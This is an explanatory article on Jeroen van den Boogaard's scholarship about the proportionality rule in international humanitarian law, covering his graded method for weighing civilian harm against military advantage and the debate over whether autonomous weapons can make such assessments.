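# Jeroen van den Boogaard on proportionality and autonomous weapons

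## Who is Jeroen van den Boogaard, and what does the proportionality rule say?

Jeroen van den Boogaard is a Dutch military lawyer and scholar of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties fight wars and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Most of his work concerns its proportionality rule, which forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain. In 2015 he applied the rule to autonomous weapons and concluded that they could not make every proportionality assessment on their own. Around 2020 he joined the Dutch delegation to the Geneva talks between states on how to regulate such weapons.

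Jeroen van den Boogaard has held several posts as a military lawyer in the Royal Netherlands Army, headed the international humanitarian law department at the Netherlands Red Cross, and served as senior legal adviser at the Ministry of Defence, according to *PhD Defense Jeroen van den Boogaard* (2019), a notice from the Amsterdam Center for International Law (ACIL). By 2019 he was assistant professor of military law at the Netherlands Defence Academy and a lecturer at the University of Amsterdam. When he reviewed the March 2024 Geneva talks in *Warning! Obstacles Ahead!* (2024), he was a legal counsel at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and still lectured in Amsterdam. He wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

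His main writings on the subject span nine years. *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), an article in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, examined which features of the rule count against the use of such weapons and which suggest that their use might protect civilians better. He returned to the question in March 2016 on the law blog *Opinio Juris*, after an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). His doctoral thesis, *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (2019), which he defended in Amsterdam that October, analysed the rule component by component. Cambridge University Press published a book based on the thesis, *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law: Refocusing the Balance in Practice* (2023). The 2024 blog post on the Geneva talks followed. He has also written for the Lieber Institute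 at West Point, the US military academy, on landmines and prisoners of war in Ukraine and on the principles of IHL.

While writing his thesis, van den Boogaard belonged to three expert groups that were trying to clarify the proportionality rule. One was a study group of the International Law Association, which published its final report in 2017. The second, convened by the ICRC and Laval University, met in Quebec in June 2016, and its report came out in 2018. The third produced Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018), which deals with the civilian harm side of the assessment. Expert work of this kind had largely replaced treaty-making. Van den Boogaard points out that in the decade before the thesis, states negotiated new treaties only on particular weapons, namely cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017.

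### The text and its parts

The proportionality rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if it is expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule also applies beyond the treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck list it as Rule 14 in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law and hold that state practice has made it binding in both international and non-international armed conflicts.

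Article 57 repeats the prohibition as part of a set of duties known as precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding civilian harm, or at least minimising it. They must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule, and must cancel or suspend one already under way if it becomes apparent that it would. Article 57(1) sets a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in every military operation, not only in attacks.

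Precautions and proportionality are separate conditions, and an attack has to meet both. According to the report of the Quebec meeting, published by the ICRC, incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions against it and did not expect it to be excessive. If a commander could easily have waited for a street to empty but attacked anyway, the attack fails the precautions condition even if the resulting harm was small compared with the military advantage.

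The civilian side of the comparison covers death, injury and damage to property. As van den Boogaard reads the rule, all civilians count equally, but objects differ in weight because the law gives special protection to cultural property and to things the population needs to survive. He would also include environmental harm, mental harm and reverberating effects (harm that follows indirectly from the initial damage), as long as reliable reports, past experience or feasible research make them foreseeable.

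Harm to enemy soldiers does not count in the proportionality calculation. Other rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, protect combatants. But van den Boogaard finds no rule of IHL that would stop a commander from firing a large artillery barrage at a single enemy fighter if no civilian harm is likely. Commanders normally avoid such excess because ammunition is scarce.

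An attacker may count only military advantages that are "concrete and direct", which excludes merely speculative ones. The treaty attaches no such qualifier to civilian harm, so a commander has to consider all the civilian harm he expects. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a harder case. The Chilcot inquiry, the official British inquiry into the war, recorded that discussion of civilian casualties had included the human cost of leaving Saddam Hussein's government in power. Van den Boogaard doubts how far preventing a regime's future victims could ever be a concrete and direct *military* advantage, however much it may matter politically.

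### Judging the decision by what the commander knew

"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to an attack's future effects. The commander must assess proportionality before the attack and keep that assessment under review during it, and a later judge must ask what the commander had reason to expect. An attack may therefore have been lawful even if it killed many civilians, provided nobody could have foreseen their presence, and it may have been unlawful when the commander ordered it even if it killed nobody.

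The review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia shows how easily assessors can end up judging proportionality by results. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal noted 10,484 strike sorties, 23,614 munitions released and about 500 civilians killed. It held that these figures did not indicate a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. Van den Boogaard remarks that the committee never explained what standard it used, and he rejects in general comparing the actual damage of a whole conflict with the tonnage of bombs dropped. Such a ratio leaves out the civilian harm the attacker expected and the military advantage it hoped to gain.

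Before the Iraq invasion, the British Ministry of Defence estimated from air operations over Iraq in 1998 and 1999 that an air campaign would kill around 150 civilians and injure 500. It thought urban fighting in Basra might add between 200 and 2,000 casualties, a range based on the Second World War. Van den Boogaard approves of the attempt to learn from earlier conflicts but questions whether experience that old was still a useful guide to the weapons of 2003. His main objection is that the inquiry's chapter on civilian casualties covers only the harm to civilians. He writes that an estimate of that harm is worthless unless someone weighs it against the military gain.

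Evidence of what an attacker expected is usually hard to get. When North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in November 2010, killing two South Korean civilians and two marines, outsiders could count the shells and the damaged buildings, but when the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court asked both governments for more information, North Korea did not reply. Even states that cooperate more readily tend to classify their proportionality assessments, partly to keep opponents from predicting their operations and partly to avoid compensation claims from victims.

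The test depends on what a commander expected, so it needs an objective standard, or any sincere belief would pass. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by the American advocacy think tank JINSA, frames the test as whether the person who launched the attack made a reasonable assessment at the moment of firing.

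Van den Boogaard proposes a graded method for comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. He accepts that reasonable commanders will sometimes disagree about whether the harm is excessive, and that a commander whose decision falls within that range of disagreement does not break the rule. Commanders also do not break it when they rely in good faith on intelligence that proves wrong, when a weapon malfunctions, when someone accidentally enters the wrong coordinates, or when the weather carries a bomb astray. But if a weapon's failure rate has already proved harmful to civilians, he says the attacker has to count that harm in advance.

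### Who applies the rule, and at which level

The proportionality rule binds states, but the people who apply it range from the leader of a small unit under fire to the staff planning a campaign. Military doctrine sorts their decisions into three levels of command, which van den Boogaard defines using NATO's terms. At the tactical level, units plan and fight battles and individual engagements. The operational level covers campaigns and major operations. At the strategic level, a nation or an alliance sets its security objectives and commits resources to achieve them.

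Van den Boogaard's tactical example is an enemy tank in a village. The attacker doesn't plan to capture the village but expects the tank to threaten its troops soon, so it considers a precision airstrike. He would weigh only the advantage of destroying that one tank against the civilian harm from that one strike.

If the attacker instead means to take the village and the surrounding area, and the airstrike is one of many attacks in that operation, the decision is made at the operational level. The advantage to be weighed may then be that of the whole operation. Italy, Germany, the United Kingdom and France made declarations on this part of the Protocol when they joined it, and van den Boogaard's reading of the rule is consistent with those declarations.

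His example at the strategic level is air defences. An attack on a single anti-aircraft system may be small in itself, but a large campaign may be unable to begin until the system is gone. A commander may take that wider advantage into account only if the civilian harm is assessed just as widely. Van den Boogaard argues that it would be wrong to credit one strike with its value to the whole war while counting only the civilians near the launcher.

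The level also changes which facts matter. A pilot attacking one target can normally ignore general malfunction rates, but a staff planning hundreds of strikes knows that some weapons will fail and some intelligence will be false, and has to plan for both. The planners can also foresee reverberating effects that a unit in the field cannot. The survival of the attacker's own soldiers matters more at the tactical level. The leader of a unit that is surrounded and pinned down may take it into account, but only within limits, because soldiers are expected under IHL to bear some risk for the sake of civilians.

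### Neighbouring rules

The proportionality rule applies only to attacks that satisfy the rule of distinction, which lets attackers target only combatants, other fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war puts the choice of a lawful target before the question of incidental harm. A deliberate attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction, so it is unlawful whatever advantage it might bring.

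In practice, the line between distinction and proportionality is not always sharp. Van den Boogaard regards the proportionality rule as an extension of the rules on distinction. His example is area bombardment, in which an attacker treats several separate military targets in a town as one. Additional Protocol I bans this, and he thinks it would also violate the proportionality rule.

Proportionality is also the name of a separate requirement that governs the decision to use force at all. A state acting in self-defence must keep its response proportionate to the attack it has suffered, taking into account the response's size, duration and effect. Van den Boogaard insists on keeping this requirement separate from the rule on civilian harm, because IHL has to bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued otherwise, claiming that a level of civilian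 harm that would be permissible in a war against Nazi Germany could not be permissible in the Falklands. If that were the law, every army convinced of its cause would claim a larger allowance for civilian harm. A trial chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone came close to granting one in 2007, when it reduced the sentences of two convicted men because their side had fought to restore the legitimate government. The appeals chamber reversed the reduction the following year.

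An operation can also meet one of the two requirements and violate the other. A huge counter-attack after a minor border incident might not cause excessive civilian harm in relation to its military advantage, but still be a disproportionate use of force by the state that ordered it.

Van den Boogaard speaks of a proportionality *rule* because he thinks IHL also contains a general *principle* of proportionality, which helps lawyers interpret vague provisions and fill gaps but cannot override specific rules. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, whom he quotes, denies that proportionality is a general principle of IHL. The rule on civilian harm applies whether or not the general principle exists.

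### Autonomous weapon systems

In 2016, van den Boogaard defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the report of the meeting that prompted his post, uses much the same definition. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), attributes a slightly different wording to US Department of Defense policy. The definition can apply to existing weapons as well as future ones. Armed forces already had scores of weapons with varying degrees of autonomy in 2016, and van den Boogaard regards some uses, such as autonomous missile defence in unpopulated areas, as mostly unproblematic.

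To recognise a target, a machine has to sort what its sensors detect into classes, such as tank and bus. To judge proportionality, it would have to compare civilian lives with military gain, which share no unit of measurement, in circumstances that change from one attack to the next. The legal scholar Craig Martin describes this judgement as complex, contextual and sophisticated in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025).

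## How does van den Boogaard say a commander should judge whether civilian harm is excessive?

Van den Boogaard says a commander should judge this in four steps. The commander assesses the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage, assigns a value to each, compares the two values, and then launches, postpones or cancels the attack. He sets out this method in chapter 14 of his 2019 thesis. The corresponding chapter of his 2023 book has the same title, *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance towards Humanity*, and makes the same plea. He recommends a checklist so that commanders in combat don't overlook a factor, but he offers no formula, because too much depends on the circumstances of each attack.

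Most of the difficulty comes from the word "excessive". The dictionary van den Boogaard consults defines it as "greater than what is normal or necessary". On that reading, harm that merely equals the military advantage is not excessive, and harm slightly greater than the advantage may not be either. He thinks this gives the attacker too much freedom, and much of his method is meant to correct this.

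### Five grades of harm and advantage

Van den Boogaard proposes that a commander grade both the civilian harm and the military advantage of an attack as marginal, minor, medium, major or massive. Earlier writers had proposed three grades, such as the marginal, substantial and high used in the commentary to a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare. Van den Boogaard thinks three grades are too few for the variety of situations in combat.

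Civilian harm is easier to grade than military advantage. The legal scholar Wright has suggested that armed forces could set rough figures, for example treating two to four expected civilian casualties as moderate and five or more as substantial. Sophisticated armed forces already refer an attack to higher command when they expect it to affect more than a certain number of civilians, and van den Boogaard thinks they could tie the five grades to those thresholds.

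Military advantage depends more on context. Another writer, Guisández Gómez, has proposed a points system based on the target's importance to each side and its distance. Van den Boogaard thinks advanced militaries could develop something similar for planned attacks, though they would probably keep it secret. A unit with no time to plan could not use it. Van den Boogaard also wants commanders to check any result against common sense, and he treats the grades as guidance that can never authorise an attack.

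The two scales form a matrix divided by a diagonal line, and harm above the line is permissible. The table below fills in the cells based on his account, assuming the attack is likely to succeed.

| Expected civilian harm | Marginal advantage | Minor advantage | Medium advantage | Major advantage | Massive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Excessive | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
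| Minor | Excessive | Close case | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Medium | Excessive | Excessive | Close case | Permitted | Permitted |
| Major | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Close case | Permitted |
| Massive | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Close case |

Van den Boogaard allows commanders a zone of reasonable disagreement around the diagonal and doesn't expect them to locate the diagonal itself exactly.

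The range of reasonable judgments may be wide. Ziv Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, observes that reasonable commanders often weigh civilian harm against military advantage differently, even when the facts are fairly clear. Marten Zwanenburg (2022), reviewing Amichai Cohen and David Zlotogorski's book on proportionality, describes research in which legal experts and military officers considered the same scenarios but did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian lives an attacker could put at risk. Cohen and Zlotogorski conclude that armed forces should focus on sound decision-making procedures. Zwanenburg agrees that procedures matter but points out that whoever drafts them still has to decide what the rule means.

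An Israeli strike in Gaza City in July 2002 led to disagreement over whether the civilian harm was excessive. A one-ton bomb killed Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, along with his wife, his daughter, another Hamas member and 13 other civilians. An Israeli commission found that the planners had expected proportionate harm but that the actual harm was disproportionate. The jurist Antonio Cassese thought the harm was undeniably disproportionate. Van den Boogaard finds that too categorical, because killing certain crucial figures might sometimes justify harm on that scale.

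If an attack is expected to bring only a marginal advantage (the left-hand column of the table), van den Boogaard says the commander must cancel or postpone it even when the expected civilian harm is also marginal, because a marginal advantage is unlikely to be "concrete and direct", as the treaty requires.

Van den Boogaard confuses the size of an advantage with its certainty here. Destroying a single sentry post may bring a small but immediate and certain advantage. He at first limits his conclusion to marginal advantages that are not concrete and direct, which is much easier to defend, but then states it without that limit.

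Van den Boogaard also points to attacks whose effects the attacker cannot contain. The harm from such an attack may not be excessive at first, but it can keep growing after the attacker has gained the whole military advantage. If the attacker can foresee this later harm, it also counts in judging whether the harm is excessive.

### The chance that the attack will succeed

Besides grading harm and advantage, van den Boogaard says a commander should consider a third factor, the probability of success. This includes both the chance of gaining the advantage and the chance that civilian harm will stay within the estimate.

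His example is an attack on a high-ranking enemy commander. Killing the commander would bring a major advantage, and the attacker expects medium civilian harm, so the attack would normally be permissible under the matrix. But if the chance of success is very small, van den Boogaard considers the harm excessive, because the civilian casualties are still certain.

Van den Boogaard wants commanders to be "pretty sure" or "very confident" about the expected outcome. He rejects the standard in the commentary to the Harvard manual, which requires only that the outcome be more likely than not. A less confident commander may still attack, but only if the expected harm is far below what near-certain success would justify.

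He illustrates the point with the American strikes aimed at Saddam Hussein in 2003. Marc Garlasco, a former chief of high-value targeting for the United States, told *60 Minutes* that 50 airstrikes on Saddam Hussein and other high-value targets had killed a "couple of hundred" civilians without hitting any of their targets. Van den Boogaard takes these figures from Wikipedia's article on Garlasco, so they are one official's account and not a documented casualty count. He criticises the strikes because the attackers knew their information was very unreliable. The poor results alone would not make the strikes unlawful.

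The attempt to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi general known as "Chemical Ali", is better documented. On 4 April 2003, British planners estimated that a strike on a house in Basra would cause 39 casualties by day or 51 by night. The British defence secretary approved the strike, but the British cancelled it after hearing that the general had left. American aircraft bombed the site the next morning. Al-Majid survived, and Human Rights Watch reported 17 civilian deaths. Van den Boogaard questions whether the strike was likely enough to succeed, but finds too little information to say how the planners took the chance of success into account.

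The chance of success also depends on how the attacker defines the aim. In August 1995, Croatian forces fired twelve artillery shells from about 25 kilometres away at the apartment building of Milan Martić, the Serb leader in Croatia's Krajina region. A witness told the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that the chance of hitting Martić was very slight, but that the Croatian forces had wanted to harass and pressure him. Disrupting his command was more achievable than killing him, but less valuable. Anyone applying van den Boogaard's third factor would have to use the same aim to judge both the advantage and the probability of success.

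The 2018 Chatham House report instead included likelihood when assigning weight to harm and advantage, so an improbable gain counts for less from the start. In the example of the enemy commander, both methods would probably lead to the same answer. Keeping probability separate forces a commander to consider it explicitly, but one who has already given an uncertain advantage less weight must take care not to discount it again.

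### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When civilian harm and military advantage are in balance, the literal reading of "excessive" allows the attack, but van den Boogaard would have the commander cancel or postpone it because the advantage is no greater than the harm. According to the summary published by ACIL, he concludes that close cases should favour civilians more than the wording of the rule may suggest. He therefore needs arguments that go beyond the ordinary meaning of "excessive".

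Van den Boogaard bases his reading of the proportionality rule partly on Additional Protocol I. Its drafters placed the rule among the provisions protecting the civilian population, and they applied the words "concrete and direct" only to the military advantage. He interprets the rule in light of the duty of constant care. He also appeals to the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of general principles where no specific rule applies, and to a general principle of proportionality.

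A commander's honest mistake does not break the proportionality rule, so civilians bear the consequences. Van den Boogaard therefore thinks it is only fair to give them some extra protection in close cases.

This argument is a good reason for wanting the rule to favour civilians, but a weaker one for saying that it already does. States could reply that they accepted the wording of the treaty and never agreed to such an exchange. Van den Boogaard also acknowledges in a footnote that sophisticated armed forces base their estimates on the worst case for civilians, which means that most of the risk does not fall on civilians. The argument is therefore weakest when applied to these forces, which are also the best equipped to use his matrix.

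The treaty's wording supports him less than he suggests. "Concrete and direct" determines which advantages a commander may count, but not how heavily to weigh them. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I supports him more firmly, since it recommends giving priority to civilian interests when there is reason to hesitate. The commentary is authoritative but does not bind states.

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt, by contrast, argues that the rule bans only attacks in which the expected harm bears no proportion at all to the aim. He rejects the idea that the slightest difference between harm and advantage decides the matter, and says that talk of balancing wrongly implies that commanders can measure the two precisely. JINSA similarly argues that "excessive" suggests a much greater imbalance than a slight excess of harm over advantage.

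Van den Boogaard replies that weighing the two sides is still the most useful model. He doesn't claim precision either, since his commander compares broad grades and may reasonably disagree with another commander. He and Schmitt mainly disagree about attacks whose expected harm is somewhat greater than the advantage. Schmitt's test could still permit such an attack, whereas van den Boogaard wants the imprecision resolved in favor of protecting civilians.

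If a commander has to cancel the attack in every close case, as his position implies, it is hard to see how reasonable commanders can disagree about such cases without any of them breaking the rule. The two ideas fit together best if a commander who is in doubt should favor civilians, but one who reasonably concluded that the military advantage was greater has not broken the rule.

### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

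A commander can violate IHL without committing a war crime. The International Criminal Court can convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack only if the expected harm was "clearly excessive". Van den Boogaard insists that commanders must follow the stricter IHL standard, which omits the word "clearly". He criticises Yoram Dinstein's view that "excessive" means disproportion beyond doubt as too close to the criminal test.

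The court's prosecutor applied that test to North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010. According to South Korean figures, about 150 shells landed in and around military areas and 30 in the neighbouring civilian area. The prosecutor found too little information to conclude that the expected harm was clearly excessive. Van den Boogaard points out that this finding does not show whether North Korea complied with the proportionality rule in IHL.

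Germany's federal prosecutor general set a similarly high threshold after an airstrike on two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in September 2009. He would have found a violation only in a case of obvious excess, such as destroying a village with hundreds of inhabitants to hit one fighter. Van den Boogaard also thinks the German colonel who ordered the strike did not break the proportionality rule, but his reason is that the colonel expected no civilian casualties and had no further way to check.

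### From one soldier to a whole campaign

Van den Boogaard applies the rule even to individual soldiers. A soldier clearing a house, for example, may find an enemy fighter in a room with civilians, and has to decide in a split second whether throwing a grenade would cause excessive harm. Van den Boogaard disagrees with a government expert who argued at the 2016 Quebec expert meeting that soldiers carrying out an ordered attack cannot assess proportionality for every bullet.

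Weapon failure rates matter more at higher levels of command. If a weapon fails in 2 of every 100 uses, a pilot dropping one bomb will probably see no failure, but a staff planning 500 strikes should expect about ten. Armed forces usually know these rates from earlier operations, tests or the manufacturer. Faulty intelligence also matters at this scale because it makes the military advantage of the whole operation less certain.

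Some factors affect a commander's decision but are not part of the legal comparison. In a large offensive, a commander will care how many of his own soldiers may die, but van den Boogaard says he may not weigh those losses against civilian casualties. Policy may also be stricter than the law. During the NATO-led operation in Afghanistan, the acceptable level of civilian harm was preferably zero, because civilian deaths could fuel the insurgency. An attack could therefore break the operation's restrictions and still comply with the proportionality rule.

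The 1999 Kosovo campaign shows how hard it is to judge proportionality from a campaign's overall totals. The tribunal prosecutor's committee reported figures that work out to about one civilian death for every 47 munitions. But the dead included at least ten people killed when a train crossed a bridge just as a NATO aircraft attacked it, and others killed in a convoy that pilots had mistaken for a military target. The attackers did not initially expect civilian casualties in either case, so these deaths are little evidence of how NATO weighed expected harm against military advantage.

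The committee discussed proportionality for only one of the five incidents it examined in detail, the bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, which killed between 10 and 17 civilians. It treated the bombing as part of a wider attack on Yugoslavia's command network and concluded that the casualties did not appear clearly disproportionate. Van den Boogaard regrets that the committee never explained whether it had also considered the civilian harm from the other strikes on that network, as judging the attack as a whole requires.

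### Proportionality as a rule and as a principle

One of van den Boogaard's reasons for favouring civilians depends on his claim that proportionality is also a general principle of IHL. He finds the same idea of moderation behind the limits on destroying enemy property, the restrictions on weapons, and the duty to take precautions. From these he infers a principle that can help interpret vague terms such as "excessive".

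Jann Kleffner objects to reading extra limits into the law of combat. He assumes that parties to a conflict may use any method the law does not expressly prohibit, so only an express restriction can limit force against military targets. Dinstein rejects the principle because he thinks combat operations plainly exclude it, and he calls the wider claim that proportionality is a general principle of international law "completely untenable".

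Their objection is strongest where the principle would create a new duty, such as a limit on the force used against enemy soldiers. It is weaker when lawyers use the principle to interpret a rule that states have already accepted. Even then, van den Boogaard has to show that the word "excessive" is open enough to allow his reading, and he cannot show that by appealing to the general principle.

He changed the emphasis in two posts for the Lieber Institute, written a year after the thesis. In *Reimagining IHL Principles Part I* (2020), he argued that the proportionality norm on civilian harm is a rule, not a principle, because it applies only when an attacker expects an attack on a military target to harm civilians. *Reimagining IHL Principles Part II* (2020) lists his own five principles for training soldiers: distinction, precautions, the ban on unnecessary suffering, protection, and humane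 treatment. He placed the proportionality rule under precautions. The posts don't rule out a broader principle of moderation, but they treat the duty to spare civilians as more central than proportionality as a principle.

### A new rule that he does not press for

Van den Boogaard also drafted an alternative to the existing rule. Its first paragraph prohibits attacks expected to kill or injure civilians, or damage specially protected objects, unless military necessity imperatively requires the attack and the expected advantage "would clearly justify" the loss. The second paragraph sets a lower standard for damage to ordinary civilian objects. It still requires military necessity and an advantage that justifies the harm, but omits the words "imperatively" and "clearly". Both paragraphs require the attacker to consider the probability of success.

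The existing rule permits incidental harm unless it is excessive, while the draft prohibits such harm unless the attacker has sufficient reason to cause it. The draft would also expressly cover medical personnel and combatants who can no longer fight. It puts these people in the second paragraph with ordinary property, which is odd because van den Boogaard says one advantage of a new rule is that it would give human life greater weight.

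Van den Boogaard does not press states to adopt the draft. He expects that they would be unwilling to change Additional Protocol I, and he fears that negotiations might produce a rule that protects civilians less and is less useful to armed forces. The draft would still require judgement, since commanders would have to decide what justifies the harm.

He sees more promise in a large survey asking military personnel and civilians where they would draw the line in a range of scenarios. The lack of agreement in the research Zwanenburg describes suggests that the survey might reveal widely differing opinions instead of a usable norm. Van den Boogaard thinks it could at least help train commanders, and raises the possibility of using artificial intelligence to extend the results to many more scenarios.

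## Can an autonomous weapon make the proportionality assessment?

In 2015 van den Boogaard asked whether the proportionality rule would prevent the lawful use of autonomous weapons. According to the abstract of *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he concluded that these weapons cannot make operational or strategic assessments "on their own", and that nobody should expect humans to be completely absent from the battlefield in the near future.

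This conclusion doesn't make the weapons unlawful, because a person could make the assessment and then use the weapon. The abstract doesn't mention single engagements at the tactical level, so van den Boogaard may have thought that a machine could judge them, or he may have left the question undecided. It is also unclear whether "unable" refers to the technology of the time or to a permanent limit.

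Van den Boogaard's thesis gives some reason to think that a single engagement would be easier to assess, because he has the attacker consider fewer factors for an isolated strike than for a whole operation. Using an unmanned weapon also removes one complication, since it has no trapped soldiers whose survival might affect the decision. But even the smallest strike may require someone to compare civilian lives with military gain.

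### Estimating the advantage and deciding what is excessive

In his 2016 post, van den Boogaard expected that complex algorithms might enable weapons to reliably perform one part of the assessment, identifying the military advantage of attacking a target. Computing had advanced exponentially, and he saw no reason why weapons that adapt themselves should be an exception. Such weapons, he thought, would independently assess what destroying a target contributes to an operation.

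That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 conclusion, because much of an operational assessment consists of establishing what a target contributes to an operation. He may have had a narrower question in mind. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, so a weapon would have to identify some advantage just to establish that its target was lawful. It could do so without determining how many civilian deaths the advantage would justify.

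Nobody has to settle whether an autonomous weapon can assess proportionality if it is used where no civilians are present. Van den Boogaard's example is below the surface of the high seas, where he saw no apparent obstacle in IHL to deploying autonomous weapons. The attacker must still verify the target, and van den Boogaard wrote in the same post that it was unclear whether autonomous weapons could do this.

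In the thesis, Van den Boogaard gives software a larger role as an adviser. He thinks that extending his proposed survey with artificial intelligence might narrow the grey area between excessive and acceptable harm. Planners and commanders could then use the resulting algorithms to help them make decisions, but would remain responsible for them. He thinks this is unlikely ever to make proportionality an objective rule. He also questions whether anyone should trust an autonomous weapon, "really only a very sophisticated 'pocket-calculator'", to decide by itself what is excessive. He had already used this comparison on the last page of the 2015 article, quoting the Dutch jurist Frits Kalshoven.

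These statements are mostly consistent if software makes the estimates and a human makes the decision. Van den Boogaard's reason for keeping the human is less clear. In 2015 he wrote that the weapons were unable to make certain assessments, whereas in 2019 he doubted that people should trust them to do so. Good enough test results could remove a worry about reliability, but not a worry that a person ought to answer for the decision to kill. The pocket-calculator comparison is compatible with either worry. It also applies equally to tactical decisions, so it cannot explain why the 2015 conclusion singles out the higher levels.

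Earlier in the same chapter, van den Boogaard doubts that even a survey of many experienced commanders could establish how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying one bridge. Software trained on such a survey would be most reliable where the respondents agreed, which is where commanders need the least help. In the grey area, it would average the respondents' conflicting answers, and a commander might mistake that average for a legal answer.

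### An autonomous weapon finds a tank

The following example is hypothetical. Van den Boogaard's thesis supplies the tank in a village, but the autonomous weapon and the details are new.

An army sends an autonomous aircraft over a district to destroy armoured vehicles. Its sensors detect a tank beside a house. Four people have entered the house and none has left. The software calculates a 90 per cent chance of destroying the tank and predicts that two of the four people will die.

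A weapon could plausibly produce all these figures from its own sensors and stored data. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) describes the formal procedure that armed forces already use to estimate civilian harm. The procedure considers the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that programmers could build a similar analysis into an autonomous weapon. They add that the result only determines how senior the officer approving the attack must be. That officer still has to judge proportionality.

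Whether two deaths would be excessive depends on facts that the aircraft's sensors may not pick up. Destroying the tank achieves almost nothing if the crew has abandoned it for lack of fuel, but the advantage may be major if the tank covers the only bridge that a brigade can use at dawn. The images could be identical in both cases. If friendly infantry are an hour away and could evacuate the house first, the duty to take precautions could rule out the airstrike. If headquarters counts the advantage of the whole operation, it must also count the civilian harm expected from the operation's other strikes.

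Headquarters could send this information to the aircraft, but its staff would then have made much of the operational assessment themselves. The aircraft would need information from headquarters even to treat the strike as purely tactical, because a camera cannot show whether the army plans to capture the village.

This argument supports the 2015 conclusion better than the pocket-calculator comparison does, and it also applies to some tactical attacks. But it counts against pilots as well as machines, because a pilot would also depend on a briefing. The important question is whether the pilot or the software is better at recognising that the briefing no longer fits the situation on the ground, and that can be tested.

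### Who has to make the assessment?

Three lawyers debated this on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog in the spring of 2015. Sebastian Wuschka's *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015) began the exchange by arguing that an autonomous weapon should have to meet at least the standard of the reasonable commander. Courts and states have spared pilots a stricter, fully objective standard because it would expose them to more danger, but that reason doesn't apply to robots. The reasonable commander standard, however, leaves some freedom of judgement, which Wuschka didn't think a machine could exercise.

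He considered three ways of programming a machine to make the assessment. Programmers could try to anticipate every situation, which he thought impossible. They could assign values in advance to targets and civilian losses, but the value of killing a particular leader depends on the state of the whole conflict. Or the machine could choose at random among the options its orders allow, on the theory that human commanders also differ arbitrarily. Wuschka rejected random choice because of the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and because human commanders use their conscience. He also relied on the Martens Clause, which refers to the public conscience. He concluded that the law does not allow anyone to entrust the assessment to an autonomous system.

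Wuschka's objection to fixed values is persuasive, and the tank example supports it. His objection that nobody can anticipate everything would also rule out human commanders. His appeal to conscience is the only objection that would rule out machines permanently, but it depends on a disputed reading of the Martens Clause.

Rebecca Crootof, then a doctoral candidate at Yale, replied two days later in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015). She agreed that nobody could yet delegate the proportionality assessment to a machine, but denied that this made the weapons unlawful. She attributed the conclusion that they were unlawful to Wuschka, although his post makes only the claim about the assessment. She considered the system a weapon, not a commander, and argued that the human who authorises its use makes the assessment beforehand, based on what is known at the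 time.

Crootof's example is the Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars. The person launching it doesn't know which radars it will attack, but the commander knows what kind of target it will attack, in what area and for how long. Crootof considers the launch lawful if the commander has first determined that anything the weapon might do within those limits would be proportionate. Suppose a Harpy could reach six radars, five in open desert and one on the roof of an occupied apartment block. If attacking the radar on the roof would be disproportionate, the commander would have to redraw the area to exclude it or not launch the weapon.

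Mark Roorda defended a similar position later that year in *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda 2015). He argues that machines do not have to be able to make proportionality calculations, and he relies on the human targeting process to keep their use lawful.

Time is a problem for this position because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch, and a bus may stop beside the radar an hour later. If nobody can recall the weapon, the assessment made before launch has to cover that possibility. Crootof would therefore generally not allow unsupervised long-range missions, or missions in unknown territory where the weapon might react unpredictably.

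A commander who launches one weapon against many targets must also know what counts as a single attack. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises a method by the researcher Jonathan Kwik, who separates attacks by how close the strikes are in time and space. In one of his examples, he concludes that a commander has launched five attacks. If a mission contains several attacks, a large military gain from one cannot automatically justify the civilian harm from another.

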